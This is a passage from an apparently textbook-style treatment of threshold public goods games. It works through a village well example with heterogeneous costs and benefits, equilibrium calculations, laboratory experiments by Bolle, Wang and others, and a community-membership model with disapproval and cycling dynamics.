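Stopping a run too early can give the wrong result. If the barrel is worth 18 and the mix of cooperators and free-riders earns 17.7, abstainers have such a small advantage that they need about 390 rounds to grow from 1% to half of the population. The cooperation rate settles within a few dozen rounds, so after 50 rounds the population looks like a stable mix with hardly any abstainers. Printing the three payoffs alongside the shares reveals the problem, because at a true rest point all strategies in use earn the same and no absent strategy would earn more.

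That check also catches mistakes in the payoffs. With a threshold of 4 and a cooperation rate of 87.6%, cooperators and free-riders should both average 17.7. A program that counts the free-rider as a contributor gives him the cooperator's chance of success without the cost, so he always averages 10 more than a cooperator and cooperation dies out from every starting point. If all three strategies persist for a long time in a large, well-mixed population, the program probably includes something that the well game does not, such as a benefit that members divide among themselves or people steadily switching strategies at random.

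A correct simulation can still depart from the equations, because they describe an infinitely large population. In *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, Fontanari (2024) showed for a related threshold game that cooperators and free-riders in a finite population coexist for a long time, but cooperators eventually die out by chance. Repeating the run with a larger population helps to distinguish chance extinction from a programming error, because the typical survival time grows exponentially with population size when the risk of loss is high.

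## Letting costs and benefits differ from person to person

So far, every household has valued the well at 30 and paid 10 for it. In reality, a household with a large vegetable garden gains more from a well than one that hardly uses water, and the same payment is a greater burden for some families than for others. Suppose that person i has a fixed benefit b_i and a fixed cost c_i, while the barrel is still worth σ to everyone. People's expectations of others also differ and affect whether they contribute, free-ride or abstain, but here we assume that everyone has the same expectations.

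If all households are identical, cooperators and free-riders can coexist in equilibrium only when both options give the same payoff, so nothing explains why one household contributes and its neighbour doesn't. When costs and benefits differ between households, almost every household has a single best option.

### Three choices on one map

The payoff formulas stay the same, with b_i and c_i in place of b and c. Let P1 be the chance that at least q − 1 of the other members contribute, and P0 the chance that at least q of them do, so that P1 − P0 is the pivotal probability. Person i then averages P1 × b_i − c_i as a cooperator, P0 × b_i as a free-rider and σ as an abstainer. Comparing these payoffs two at a time gives three rules:

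- Contributing beats free-riding if c_i is less than (P1 − P0) × b_i.
- Contributing beats abstaining if c_i is less than P1 × b_i − σ.
- Free-riding beats abstaining if b_i is more than σ/P0.

Each rule is a straight line on a graph with the benefit b on the horizontal axis and the cost on the vertical axis. People below both sloping lines contribute. People to the right of the vertical line at σ/P0 and above the sloping line (P1 − P0) × b free-ride. Everyone else abstains.

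The three lines meet at one point. The two sloping lines cross where P1 × b − σ equals (P1 − P0) × b, which simplifies to b = σ/P0, and the vertical line lies at that same value of b. A person at that point would do equally well in any of the three roles.

Suppose that P1 is 93.3% and P0 is 67.3%, as they will turn out to be in the example below, and that the barrel is worth 10. Five households then compare their options as follows:

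| Benefit | Cost | Contribute | Free-ride | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 10 | contribute |
| 50 | 15 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 10 | free-ride |
| 20 | 8 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 10 | free-ride |
| 13 | 1 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 10 | contribute |
| 13 | 3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10 | abstain |

People who value the well at less than 10.7 abstain even if paying would cost them nothing. Those who value it at more than 14.9 always join, and they pay if their cost is below 26% of their benefit. The people who care least about the well therefore abstain, while free-riders want it enough to give up the barrel for it but find paying too expensive for the difference it makes.

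Between 10.7 and 14.9, nobody free-rides. The fourth household in the table joins only because it can raise the chance of a well from 67% to 93% by paying. Without that increase, it would be better off with a barrel.

The map loses a region in two special cases. If all five members must pay, P0 is 0 and nobody free-rides. If there is no barrel, σ is 0 and nobody abstains, so only the ratio of cost to benefit matters.

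### Making expectations come true

The map shows what people do given P1 and P0, but those probabilities depend on what people do. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that the choices people make given P1 and P0 produce those same probabilities.

Take groups of five, a threshold of 2 and a barrel worth 10, and let other participants fill the places of abstainers. Benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 60 and costs between 0 and 20, independently of each other. The averages are 30 and 10, as in the population of identical households. The calculation has four steps:

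1. Guess the cooperation rate f among participants.
2. Work out the probabilities. With a threshold of 2, P1 = 1 − (1 − f)⁴ and P0 = P1 − 4f(1 − f)³.
3. Draw the map and measure the share of people in each region.
4. Divide the cooperators by all participants. If the result equals the guess, it is an equilibrium.

Benefits and costs are evenly spread, so a region's share of the population is its area divided by the area of the whole map, 60 × 20 = 1,200. If the guess is that 49.04% of participants cooperate, the cooperators' region consists of a small triangle with an area of 8.0 and, to the right of the vertical line, an area of 438.6 under the line (P1 − P0) × b. Together these make up 37% of the map. Free-riders occupy the other 464.2 to the right of the vertical line, or 39% of the map, and the remaining 24% of people abstain. Cooperators are therefore 446.6 out of 910.8, or 49.0% of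 participants, which matches the guess.

| Role | Share of population | Average benefit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 37% | 41.5 | 5.4 |
| Free-riders | 39% | 33.1 | 14.3 |
| Abstainers | 24% | 7.3 | 10.2 |

For other distributions, a program can draw 100,000 random pairs of benefit and cost, apply the three rules to each and count.

### What the differences change

At the same threshold, letting households differ raises the share of participants who pay from 41% to 49% and the share of wells that succeed from 69% to 80%. Those who pay are mostly people with low costs. Their average cost is 5.4, compared with 10 for the average person.

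Differences in costs and benefits also make a project easier to start. Among identical households that work out their best reply, participation collapses if fewer than 24% of participants cooperate. In the mixed population the limit is about 4.5%, because some people value the well at nearly 60 and can contribute at almost no cost. They join when hardly anyone else would, and their payments make joining attractive to others. But everyone abstaining is still an equilibrium, since nobody can dig the well alone.

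A higher threshold gives a less favourable result. With a threshold of 4 and the same spread of costs and benefits, 81% of participants cooperate and 77% of wells succeed. Among identical households, both figures are 88%. A group that needs four contributors out of five cannot rely on the people with the lowest costs alone. Cooperation is still easier to start, since best-repliers give up only when it is below 39%, compared with 71% among identical households.

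The outside option also has a new effect. When everyone is identical, a barrel worth 10 leaves the cooperation rate at the stable mix unchanged. In the mixed population with a threshold of 2, a better barrel raises it:

| Value of barrel | Cooperation rate among participants | Cooperators | Free-riders | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 10 | 49% | 37% | 39% | 24% |
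| 15 | 51% | 33% | 32% | 35% |

The people who value the well least choose the barrel. Most of them would otherwise have free-ridden, because a small benefit seldom justifies paying. When the barrel is worth 10, 80% of the remaining groups' wells succeed instead of 74%. But there are fewer groups, and the share of cooperators in the whole population falls.

If the abstainers' places stay empty, the same method works with x in place of f. The shares become 44% cooperators, 29% free-riders and 27% abstainers. More people pay than when others fill the places, because a payment is decisive more often (31% of the time instead of 26%). But because of the empty places, only 73% of the wells succeed.

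### Why switching all at once overshoots

An equilibrium is of little use if people cannot reach it, so the next table shows what people would do if they all expected a given cooperation rate and chose their best reply to it.

| Expected cooperation rate | Cooperators | Free-riders | Abstainers | Resulting cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 53% | 7% | 40% | 89% |
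| 40% | 49% | 22% | 30% | 69% |
| 49% | 37% | 39% | 24% | 49% |
| 60% | 22% | 58% | 20% | 28% |
| 80% | 4% | 79% | 17% | 5% |

The more cooperation people expect, the less they cooperate, so expected and actual cooperation match at only one rate. Near that rate, each additional percentage point of expected cooperation lowers actual cooperation by about 2.1 points, a slope of −2.1.

Suppose that everyone reconsiders at the same time and expects the last round's cooperation rate to continue. A rate of 50%, which is within one percentage point of the equilibrium, then leads to 47%, followed by 53%, 40%, 69% and 14%. At 14%, only people willing to pay find it worthwhile to join, so the next rate is 100%. Everyone then expects the well to succeed without their contribution, so five sixths of the population join, none of them pays, and the rate drops to zero. In the next round everyone takes a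 barrel, and no wells are built.

If only some people reconsider in each round, the population changes more gradually because the others keep their choices. When a tenth of the population reconsiders at a time, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 31% per round once the population is close to it. The population settles as long as fewer than about 64% reconsider at once. Above that, each round overshoots the equilibrium and leaves the population farther from it than before.

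A computer program that looks for the equilibrium has the same problem. If it replaces each guess with the result, it will jump around without finding the answer. Moving only a third of the way from the guess to the result works much better. From a first guess of 40%, the next two guesses are 49.7% and 49.0%. With higher thresholds, though, this procedure may miss an unstable equilibrium.

### When only you know your own cost

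The calculation also describes a single small group whose members know their own costs and benefits but only the distribution of everyone else's, so each member treats the others as random draws from the population. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. In its equilibria, among people with the same benefit, those whose cost is below a certain cut-off contribute and the rest do not.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1988), in *Private incentives in social dilemmas*, analysed a game of this kind in which the good is either provided or not. Players are altruistic, but none knows exactly how altruistic the others are. Altruism gives players another reason to contribute, so it acts like a lower cost. Palfrey and Rosenthal presented their model as a more rigorous alternative to explanations based on greed, fear and trust, and found support for it in existing experiments where people chose only whether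 to contribute.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) then tested the approach in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*. Three players each had an endowment that the others could not see. If two of them gave theirs up, all three received a benefit. A player's endowment was therefore the cost of contributing.

To find the cut-off in the well example, suppose that two of three households must pay, the well is worth 30 to each of them, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and there is no barrel. If households pay whenever their cost is below a cut-off C, each pays with probability f = C/20. A household's payment is decisive if exactly one of the other two pays, which has probability 2f(1 − f). A household whose cost is exactly C must be indifferent, so C = 30 × 2f(1 − f). Apart from the equilibrium in which nobody pays, the solution is f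 = 2/3 and C = 13.3. A household with a cost of 13 therefore pays, and one with a cost of 14 does not.

When players chose at the same time without communicating, the data strongly supported the equilibrium model. When they could first send a simple message, the results were mixed. Players paid close attention to the messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent. *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* later studied groups of three with a threshold of two and private costs of contributing. It compared simple two-way messages, a larger set of numerical messages and free text chat, and worked out theoretical limits on how much each could help.

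Cut-off rules also apply to public goods without a threshold. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) used one for linear public goods, where an individual contributes if the private good is worth little enough to him relative to the public good. A selfish person's cut-off there depends only on the payoffs. With a threshold, it also depends on what the others are likely to do, so it has to be found as a fixed point.

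Barbieri and Malueg solve a related problem in which people choose how much to give. Their contributors have private values, with a refund and a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range. Each additional unit of money then raises the chance of success by the same amount, so a contributor needs to know only how much the others will give in total on average. His best contribution is half the amount by which his own value exceeds that average, or nothing if it doesn't.

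Suppose two contributors have values spread evenly between 0 and 60. Each gives nothing if his value is below 10.3, and otherwise gives half of the excess over 10.3. The average contribution under this rule is also 10.3, so the threshold is consistent with the contributions it produces, as in the well game. With this kind of threshold, the equilibrium remains unique for any number of contributors, even if their values come from different distributions.

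They also show that total contributions rise when one contributor's value becomes harder to predict, because that person's average contribution rises by more than the others' contributions fall. The others end up better off and that person worse off. A wider spread of values raises the person's average contribution because contributions can't fall below zero when the value is low, but increase with the value when it is high.

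### When everyone knows who has the lowest cost

The group's total cost is lowest when the members with the lowest costs contribute, but this isn't guaranteed even if members know one another's costs. Any set of exactly q contributors can be an equilibrium if each contributor's benefit exceeds his cost, even if the contributors have the highest costs in the group.

*On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) studies games in which the ratio of cost to benefit differs from person to person. In an equilibrium where people randomise, a person is willing to do so only if his probability of being pivotal equals his ratio. That probability depends on what the others do, so each person's behaviour must help keep others willing to randomise.

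Suppose Anna's cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.5. If the project needs both of them to pay, Anna's payment is decisive when Ben pays, so Ben must pay 20% of the time to keep her indifferent between paying and not paying. By the same reasoning, Anna must pay 50% of the time. Anna, who has the lower ratio, pays more often. If one payment is enough, Anna's payment is decisive when Ben doesn't pay, so Ben must pay 80% of the time and Anna 50%. In this case, Anna pays less often.

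Bolle proves that this pattern holds more generally. If two people play equivalent roles and some successful group of the smallest possible size includes both, the one with the lower ratio contributes more often. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough, the person with the lower ratio contributes less often. The map of cooperators, free-riders and abstainers has no such reversal, because in a large population where people don't know whom they will meet, a lower ratio always makes a person more willing to contribute.

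Some people may also matter more than others. Bolle calls a member irreplaceable if no project can succeed without him, as with the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In an equilibrium where such a member randomises and gets no refund, he does no better on average than if he never contributed, because he randomises only when both choices give him the same expected payoff. That payoff is zero, since he gets nothing when he doesn't contribute. With a refund, contributing is always among his best choices.

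Bolle applies this to the Kyoto Protocol, which was to take effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States did not ratify, and the treaty came into force in 2005, after Russia joined. Bolle argues that a threshold close to 100% would have been better, because in an equilibrium where people randomise, anyone who might contribute gets at most his benefit less his cost. He would be certain to get that amount if everyone's contribution were required and everyone contributed.

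The advice depends on everyone wanting the project at the price. In the mixed population of the well example, a third of people would rather have a barrel worth 10 than pay for a well certain to succeed. In a fixed hamlet of five households from this population, there is only a 13% chance that all five would prefer to pay. Bolle recognises part of the problem and suggests that only countries that almost certainly gain more than they pay should sign.

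### Do people with lower costs pay more often?

Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, returns to his experiment with Spiller. In two versions of the experiment, with 272 students, costs differed within the group but the benefit was 20 for everyone. The costs were 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 in one version and 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the other. Each subject kept the same cost for 32 rounds, eight at each threshold from 1 to 4, and played with a new mix of people in each round. Nobody could opt out.

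The share of subjects who contributed in the version with the larger differences was:

| Threshold | Cost 2 | Cost 4 | Cost 6 | Cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 34% | 23% | 28% |
| 2 | 78% | 61% | 40% | 42% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% | 69% | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 88% |

People with lower costs generally contributed more often, even at a threshold of 1, where randomising should produce the opposite pattern. In the version with smaller differences, selfish players who all randomised at that threshold would contribute 26%, 33%, 39% and 44% of the time as their costs rose from 4.5 to 6. The actual figures were 39%, 50%, 33% and 25%. Bolle also cites experiments by Przepiorka and Diekmann in which one person was enough to punish a free-rider. Groups tended to leave the punishing to the member with the lowest cost.

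But cost did not fully determine who volunteered. In the version with the larger differences, 28% of those with a cost of 8 volunteered when one contribution was enough, although someone else in the group could have contributed at a cost of 2. Bolle explains the data with a mixture of types. Some people aim for the outcome with the highest total payoff, in which those with the lowest costs contribute. A larger group prefers equilibria in which everyone shares the burden, and small minorities always or never contribute.

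This explanation fits most of the data well, but only after Bolle adjusts the ratios to allow for altruism and similar motives. In one of the two laboratories, the adjustment raises the lowest ratio from 0.1 to 0.33 and lowers the highest from 0.4 to 0.30, so the people who randomise in his model behave almost as if their costs were equal. That may reflect a real sense of fairness, or the adjustment may be compensating for a flaw in the model.

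Another part of the experiment tested whether only the ratio of cost to benefit matters. Two members of each group had a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, and the other two had a cost of 8 and a benefit of 20. Spiller and Bolle found that people with the same ratio contributed equally often. The two kinds of player contributed 35% and 37% of the time at a threshold of 1, and 61% and 63% at a threshold of 3. The gap was larger at a threshold of 4, where they contributed 74% and 81% of the time.

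An exit would break this equivalence. If the barrel is worth 10, a player with a benefit of 10 would never gain by joining, because the barrel is worth as much to him as the whole project. A player with the same ratio of 0.4 but a benefit of 20 would gain if he expected enough others to contribute.

### Unequal wealth and disagreement about fair shares

People can also differ in how much they can give. In *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (2023), Wang, Couto and colleagues had 558 participants play in pairs for 20 rounds, then another 20 with a new partner and in the opposite role. In each round, both players received some money and chose how much of it to contribute. If the contributions reached a threshold, each player got a reward of 20.

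| Version | Money in each round | Value of each unit contributed | Rounds in which pairs reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24 and 24 | 1 and 1 | 94.9% |
| Moderately unequal money | 32 and 16 | 1 and 1 | 76.5% |
| Very unequal money | 36 and 12 | 1 and 1 | 77.3% |
| Moderately unequal productivity | 24 and 24 | 2 and 1 | 88.6% |
| Very unequal productivity | 24 and 24 | 3 and 1 | 94.2% |

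The threshold was always the amount the pair would reach if both gave half of their money. When one player had 36 and the other 12, it was 24. Equal amounts would mean 12 each, which was everything the poorer player had, while equal proportions would mean 18 and 6. Both are equilibria, so if the players expect different ones, they can easily miss the threshold. When only productivity differs, equal amounts and equal proportions both mean 12 each, so this problem does not arise.

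In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said it was fairest for both players to give the same proportion of their money. But players with 36 gave 39% of their money on average, while those with 12 gave 61%. Most failures happened because the richer player gave less than half or because both did. Fairness could also raise the total cost. When one player's contributions counted triple, that player could reach the threshold of 48 alone by giving 16, but most pairs gave 12 each, or 24 in total.

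Wang and colleagues then tested whether the replicator dynamics predicted these results. When every possible contribution started out equally common, the equations predicted that nobody would contribute in the first three versions and that only the more productive player would contribute in the other two. When the researchers started from people's actual first-round contributions, the equations predicted the most common final outcome in all five versions. The equations described how contributions changed reasonably well, but they could not predict the expectations people started with.

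The theoretical study *Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players* (2023) seems to point the other way. It shows that inequality can remove the equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because that equilibrium disappears if one player can reach the threshold alone and finds it worthwhile. Suppose two players can contribute at most 60 between them. If each can supply 30, the no-contribution equilibrium exists for any threshold above 30. If one can supply 48 and the other 12, it exists only for thresholds above 48.

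The proof assumes that the reward is worth at least as much as a player's endowment, which was not true in the experiment. The richer player could have reached the threshold of 24 alone, but only by giving 24 to get 20. With unequal productivity, one player could profitably reach the threshold alone, so inequality did remove the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Even so, these pairs succeeded no more often than equal pairs, as we would expect if people were already avoiding that equilibrium.

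Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, asked whether unequal money does harm only in threshold games. They compared threshold and linear games in 16 versions with more than 1,600 participants, reusing earlier data for three of the threshold versions. In some versions, the player with more money was also more productive.

In the linear games, this combination gave groups the largest total gain. The more productive player had more money to contribute, and pairs contributed about 70% of what they had. When the richer player was the less productive one, contributions fell to about 55%. In the threshold games, unequal money reduced the total gain whether or not the richer player was more productive. Pairs did worst in the early rounds, while they were working out who should give how much. Groups of four had the same problem in all 20 rounds.

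The researchers explain the contrast by how players respond to each other. In a linear game, players tend to match their partner's contribution from the previous round, and everyone gets the same payoff if all give everything. In a threshold game, giving more can lead a partner to give less, so players need to agree on a division instead.

Those participants could choose any amount, whereas households in the well game either pay or don't. Wang and colleagues suggest studying unequal costs in pay-or-don't games. Spiller and Bolle's experiment did so, and when all four people had to pay, they contributed more often in the versions with unequal costs than in those where everyone had the same ratio of cost to benefit. But that ratio was 0.4 in the equal versions and averaged about 0.25 in the unequal ones, so paying was a better deal for most people in the unequal groups, and the result doesn't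 show that inequality itself helped.

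## A complete model with individual differences: joining a community

The households in the last section differed in how much they valued the well and in what a payment cost them. Members of a choir, a sports club or a charity also differ in how much they enjoy belonging and in how much they mind when the members who do the work think badly of them. Phan, Waldeck and colleagues (2005), in *Adoption and Cooperation in Communities*, built a model on these two differences. They started from the observation that members of non-profit organisations divide roughly into those who do the work and those who only consume what others provide, and that this division seems to last.

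Each person can join and cooperate, join and free-ride, or stay out. Everyone has two fixed traits:

- Willingness w_i is what person i gets from joining before counting anything the other members bring. It is negative for people who would rather spend their evenings elsewhere.
- The disapproval weight a_i measures how much the disapproval of cooperators troubles person i when he free-rides.

(Phan and colleagues write these traits as x_i and y_i, which would clash with the population shares x and y.) The payoffs are:

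- Cooperator: w_i + j(x + y) + g x − c
- Free-rider: w_i + j(x + y) + g x − a_i x
- Abstainer: 0

The term j(x + y) is the pleasure of company, which grows with the number of members. The term g x is the benefit of the cooperators' work, which all members share. Their sum is V, the value of belonging. A cooperator bears a fixed cost c, while a free-rider suffers disapproval in proportion to the number of cooperators.

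No contribution is decisive in this model because the community is large. One person's work does not noticeably change its size or benefits, so a selfish member who felt no disapproval would never contribute.

### Who joins and who pays

Suppose that a community of everyone would be worth 10 in company, and that the work of a whole population of cooperators would be worth 20. Cooperating costs 10. Willingness ranges evenly from −30 to 30 and disapproval weights range evenly from 0 to 100, independently of each other. In equilibrium, as the calculation below confirms, 46% of people cooperate, 15% free-ride and 39% stay out. The value of belonging is then 10 × 0.61 + 20 × 0.46, or 15.3, and four people compare their options as follows:

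| Willingness | Disapproval weight | Cooperate | Free-ride | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15.3 | 23.0 | 0 | free-ride |
| 10 | 50 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 0 | cooperate |
| −10 | 5 | −4.7 | 3.0 | 0 | free-ride |
| −10 | 50 | −4.7 | −17.7 | 0 | stay out |

Three borders separate the roles:

- Cooperating beats free-riding if a_i is more than c/x.
- Cooperating beats staying out if w_i is more than c − V.
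- Free-riding beats staying out if w_i is more than a_i x − V.

On a graph with the disapproval weight on the horizontal axis and willingness on the vertical axis, the first border is a vertical line, at 21.8 in the example. To its right, a horizontal line separates cooperators from abstainers, and to its left, a sloping line separates free-riders from abstainers. All three lines meet at one point, as on the map for threshold goods.

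Different kinds of people fill the roles, though. Free-riders on that map are people whose cost of contributing is too high. In the community, they are people who care little about disapproval, so two people with the same costs and the same wish to belong can behave differently if one minds disapproval less.

Disapproval also turns some people away instead of making them contribute. The fourth person in the table would join if he could free-ride without blame, since belonging would be worth 5.3 to him. About 15% of the population are in this position.

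### Calculating the equilibrium shares

Let R(t) be the share of people whose willingness is above t, and let disapproval weights range evenly from 0 up to d, which is 100 in the example. A fraction c/(dx) of people then have weights below the vertical border. The equilibrium shares satisfy

x = [1 − c/(dx)] × R(c − V)

y = [c/(dx)] × [average of R(t − V) for t between 0 and c]

The second equation contains an average because the disapproval cost a_i x varies among the people to the left of the border. It ranges evenly from 0, for those who don't care, to c, for those on the border. Both equations apply only if x is at least c/d. With fewer cooperators than that, even the most sensitive person would suffer less from disapproval than from the cost of cooperating, so nobody would cooperate.

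In the example, 21.8% of people have weights below the border. Of the other 78.2%, 58.8% have a willingness above −5.3 and join, so 46% of all people are cooperators. Those below the border would suffer an average disapproval cost of 5, and 67% of them join, so 15% of all people are free-riders. Both shares match those used to calculate the value of 15.3, so this is an equilibrium.

There is also an equilibrium without cooperators. Free-riding then carries no blame, and people join if their willingness and the pleasure of company add up to more than 0. In the example, 60% of people join and nobody works. The barrel rules out such a state in the well game, but here people still join for the company.

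A companion paper, *Cooperation and free-riding with moral costs* (2005), omits the option to abstain. With the example's cost and weights, 89% of people would then cooperate and 11% would free-ride. When people may abstain, only 76% of members cooperate. Abstainers do not disapprove of anyone, so free-riders face less disapproval, and the cost of cooperating keeps some sensitive people from joining.

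### A threshold that nobody built in

In this model, each extra cooperator adds the same benefit, but the community still has a tipping point because disapproval is weak when cooperators are few.

Suppose a fixed share R of the population is willing to join and pay. The first equation becomes x² − Rx + Rc/d = 0, which has two solutions if R is more than 4c/d. The smaller solution lies between c/d and 2c/d and is unstable, while the larger one is above 2c/d and stable. Cooperation therefore generally lasts only if cooperators make up at least 2c/d of the population, or 20% in the example.

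The exact tipping point also depends on how membership responds. If 20% of the example population initially cooperate, 40% free-ride and everyone reconsiders at once, the share of cooperators rises to 25%, then 30%, and eventually 46%. If it starts at 12%, with the same 40% free-riding, it falls to 8% and then to zero.

Cooperation can also end abruptly when people become less willing to join. As average willingness falls from 0 to −4.6, the share of cooperators shrinks from 46% to 23% and membership drops from 61% to 44%. If willingness falls any further, the stable mix no longer exists and the remaining cooperators disappear. Membership then rises to 51%, because nobody is left to disapprove of the free-riders.

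### How a community can cycle

Ma, Gonçalves and colleagues (2009), in *Cycles of cooperation and free-riding in social systems*, study a version in which the value of joining is proportional to the community's size. They find fixed points, where cooperators and free-riders coexist, and cycles, in which the community's size and the shares of both groups vary periodically.

When cooperators become more common in the community, disapproval grows and drives out free-riders. The community shrinks, which makes it less attractive to cooperators too. As they leave, disapproval fades, free-riders come back, and the larger community attracts cooperators again. Cycles also occur in the multiplied pool, but there they arise because small groups make contributing worthwhile.

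Whether this produces a lasting cycle depends on when people reconsider. Under one-at-a-time updating, one randomly chosen person picks their best reply at each step. The table shows results for one set of parameters as average willingness minus the cost of cooperating rises. This difference is always negative, so an average person would lose by cooperating in an empty community.

| Average willingness minus cost | What changes under one-at-a-time updating |
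|---|---|
| −4.097 | Two mixed states appear, both unstable |
| −3.617 | One becomes stable, but only for populations that start inside a closed loop around it |
| −3.498 | The loop disappears, and many more starting points lead to the stable state |
| −3.420 | A second stable mixed state appears, together with another unstable one |
| −3.115 | The older stable state merges with that unstable one, and both vanish |

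Between −3.420 and −3.115, the same community can therefore settle into either of two mixes or lose all its cooperators. The older mix can be stable with fewer than 2c/d cooperators. Free-riders help keep it stable because any rise in cooperation makes some of them leave, and the smaller community then attracts fewer cooperators.

If everyone reconsiders simultaneously, the mixed states are the same but their stability differs. The older one is unstable over a wider parameter range, and between −3.350 and −3.273 a stable cycle surrounds it. In that range, a population that starts near this state keeps cycling, while one that starts elsewhere may reach the other mix or lose its cooperators.

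This range of parameter values is narrow, and real members neither all reconsider at once nor take turns. But cycling does not require simultaneous updating, since other parameter values give a stable cycle when members update one at a time. The one-at-a-time equations have only two variables, so they cannot produce chaos. Numerical searches have found no chaos under simultaneous updating, but nobody has ruled it out.

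Simulations of 1,000 people who reconsidered their choices at the same time agreed closely with the equations. The populations followed long, winding paths, and the shares of cooperators and free-riders oscillated even with parameters for which the equations predict no lasting cycle. Someone who watched such a community for a limited time could easily mistake a slow approach to equilibrium for a permanent cycle.

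### How much depends on the distributions

Cooperators and free-riders coexist in this model only because people differ in sensitivity. If everyone in the example had the average weight of 50, all members would cooperate whenever more than 20% of the population cooperated, and none would otherwise. Either 67% of people would join and all of them cooperate, or 60% would join and none cooperate. In the well game, by contrast, identical people can settle into a stable mix.

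The value 2c/d assumes that weights are spread evenly upward from zero. If even the least sensitive person had a weight of 20, nobody would free-ride once half of the population cooperated. The example also assumes that the two traits are unrelated. If people who love the community also care more about its members' opinions, more of the sensitive people join, and the community has more cooperators.

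The distribution of willingness matters most for the community's size. When nobody cooperates, the model reduces to a choice between joining and not joining. Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) analyse this choice for a wide range of distributions in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, with examples such as joining a strike, attending a seminar and subscribing to a telephone network. They find that two stable levels of membership can exist if the pull of other members is strong enough relative to the spread of willingness; for a normal distribution, it must exceed about 2.5 standard deviations. They also show that the general pattern depends only on broad features of the distribution, such as how many peaks it has and whether it has limits. Exact values like −3.350 depend on the particular distribution.

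### Disapproval that costs nothing

Cooperators in the model lose nothing by disapproving of free-riders. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) point out that constant monitoring and accurate moral judgement tend to take effort, so people can exploit a system of reputation by leaving that work to others. The community would have the same problem if disapproving took even a little effort. A cooperator who kept quiet would then do better than one who spoke up, and hardly anyone would notice his silence among so many. Disapproval would fade, and people would lose their only reason to cooperate.

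The assumption is easier to defend if the penalty for free-riding is guilt, because no one has to enforce it. Traxler and Spichtig (2010) use a similar rule in *Social Norms and the Indirect Evolution of Conditional Cooperation*, where sanctions weaken as free-riding spreads and some people are more sensitive to them than others. They interpret the sanctions mainly as guilt, remorse or loss of self-esteem.

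They then ask what happens if sensitivity evolves, as parents and peers pass on the attitudes that serve people best. When sanctions reduce a person's payoff more than contributing would, sensitive people do better and sensitivity spreads, which strengthens the sanctions further. When sanctions reduce it less, sensitivity declines and the sanctions weaken. A mix of cooperators and free-riders is therefore never stable in the long run if people face only one kind of situation. The mixes in the community model may last only as long as people's weights stay fixed.

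Traxler and Spichtig get a different result when people move between situations, such as clean parks and littered ones. People of middling sensitivity then do best, cooperating where most others cooperate and free-riding where most others do not cooperate.

In the model, abstainers also face no disapproval. But *Merely Opting Out of a Public Good Is Moralized* (Delton, Nemirow and colleagues, 2013) reports nine studies, one of them with a representative sample of almost 1,000 American adults, showing that people condemn those who merely decline to contribute. In one study, students read about a carwash to raise money for a hiking trip. The money would either pay every hiker's expenses or go only to those who washed cars. Nobody in the story had benefited yet.

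People condemned opting out more when non-contributors could share the benefit. Delton and colleagues explain this as a precaution, since blaming an innocent person does little harm compared with letting free-riding spread. In the model, only community members receive the benefits, so outsiders should escape much of the blame, but anyone can join without contributing.

If abstainers were blamed as much as free-riders, disapproval could no longer drive anyone out of the community, because leaving would bring no relief from it. A rise in cooperation would then no longer shrink the community, and the mechanism behind the cycles would disappear.

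### A large community or a cooperative one

Phan and colleagues ask whether a community with many free-riders may be collectively better than a smaller one made up mostly of cooperators. The example suggests that the answer depends on what members come for. The next table divides a total value of 30 between company and work in three ways. It compares the mixed equilibrium with the one in which nobody cooperates, using payoffs averaged over the whole population, with 0 for people who stay out.

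| Value of company / of work | Members in the mixed equilibrium | Average payoff | Members when nobody cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 30 | 55% | 9.3 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 10 / 20 | 61% | 11.1 | 60% | 10.8 |
| 20 / 10 | 65% | 12.8 | 75% | 16.9 |

The cooperative community is larger and better when members come mainly for the work that others do. If they come mainly for company, the community without cooperators is larger and better, because nobody bears the cost of working and nobody stays away for fear of disapproval. A social club could therefore lose by shaming members who never help, whereas a volunteer fire brigade needs its members to help. The averages don't include what outsiders gain from the members' work, which may be most of a fire brigade's value.

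## Adding chance, small populations and neighbours

The equations used so far describe a population so large that chance averages out, where anyone can meet anyone and everyone learns at the same speed. These equations can give misleading results for a village of 20 people, a neighbourhood where people deal only with those next door, or a group whose members sometimes fail to turn up.

Almost all published results on these cases concern the linear game, in which a pool is multiplied and shared. The exception is the game studied by Pacheco and colleagues, which has a threshold but no abstainers. The figures for the well game follow from its payoffs.

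### Small populations and rare experiments

In the equations for the linear game, the mix of strategies in a large population moves around a closed loop. In a population of 100, chance shifts the mix from one loop to another until a strategy dies out, and imitation cannot bring that strategy back. Modellers therefore let people occasionally try a strategy at random. If these random trials are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or vanishes before the next one appears. The population then nearly always uses a single strategy, so it is useful to calculate how long it stays with each.

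The answer depends on the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* derives it for a population of size M:

fixation probability = 1 / (1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + … + g₁g₂…g₍M−1₎)

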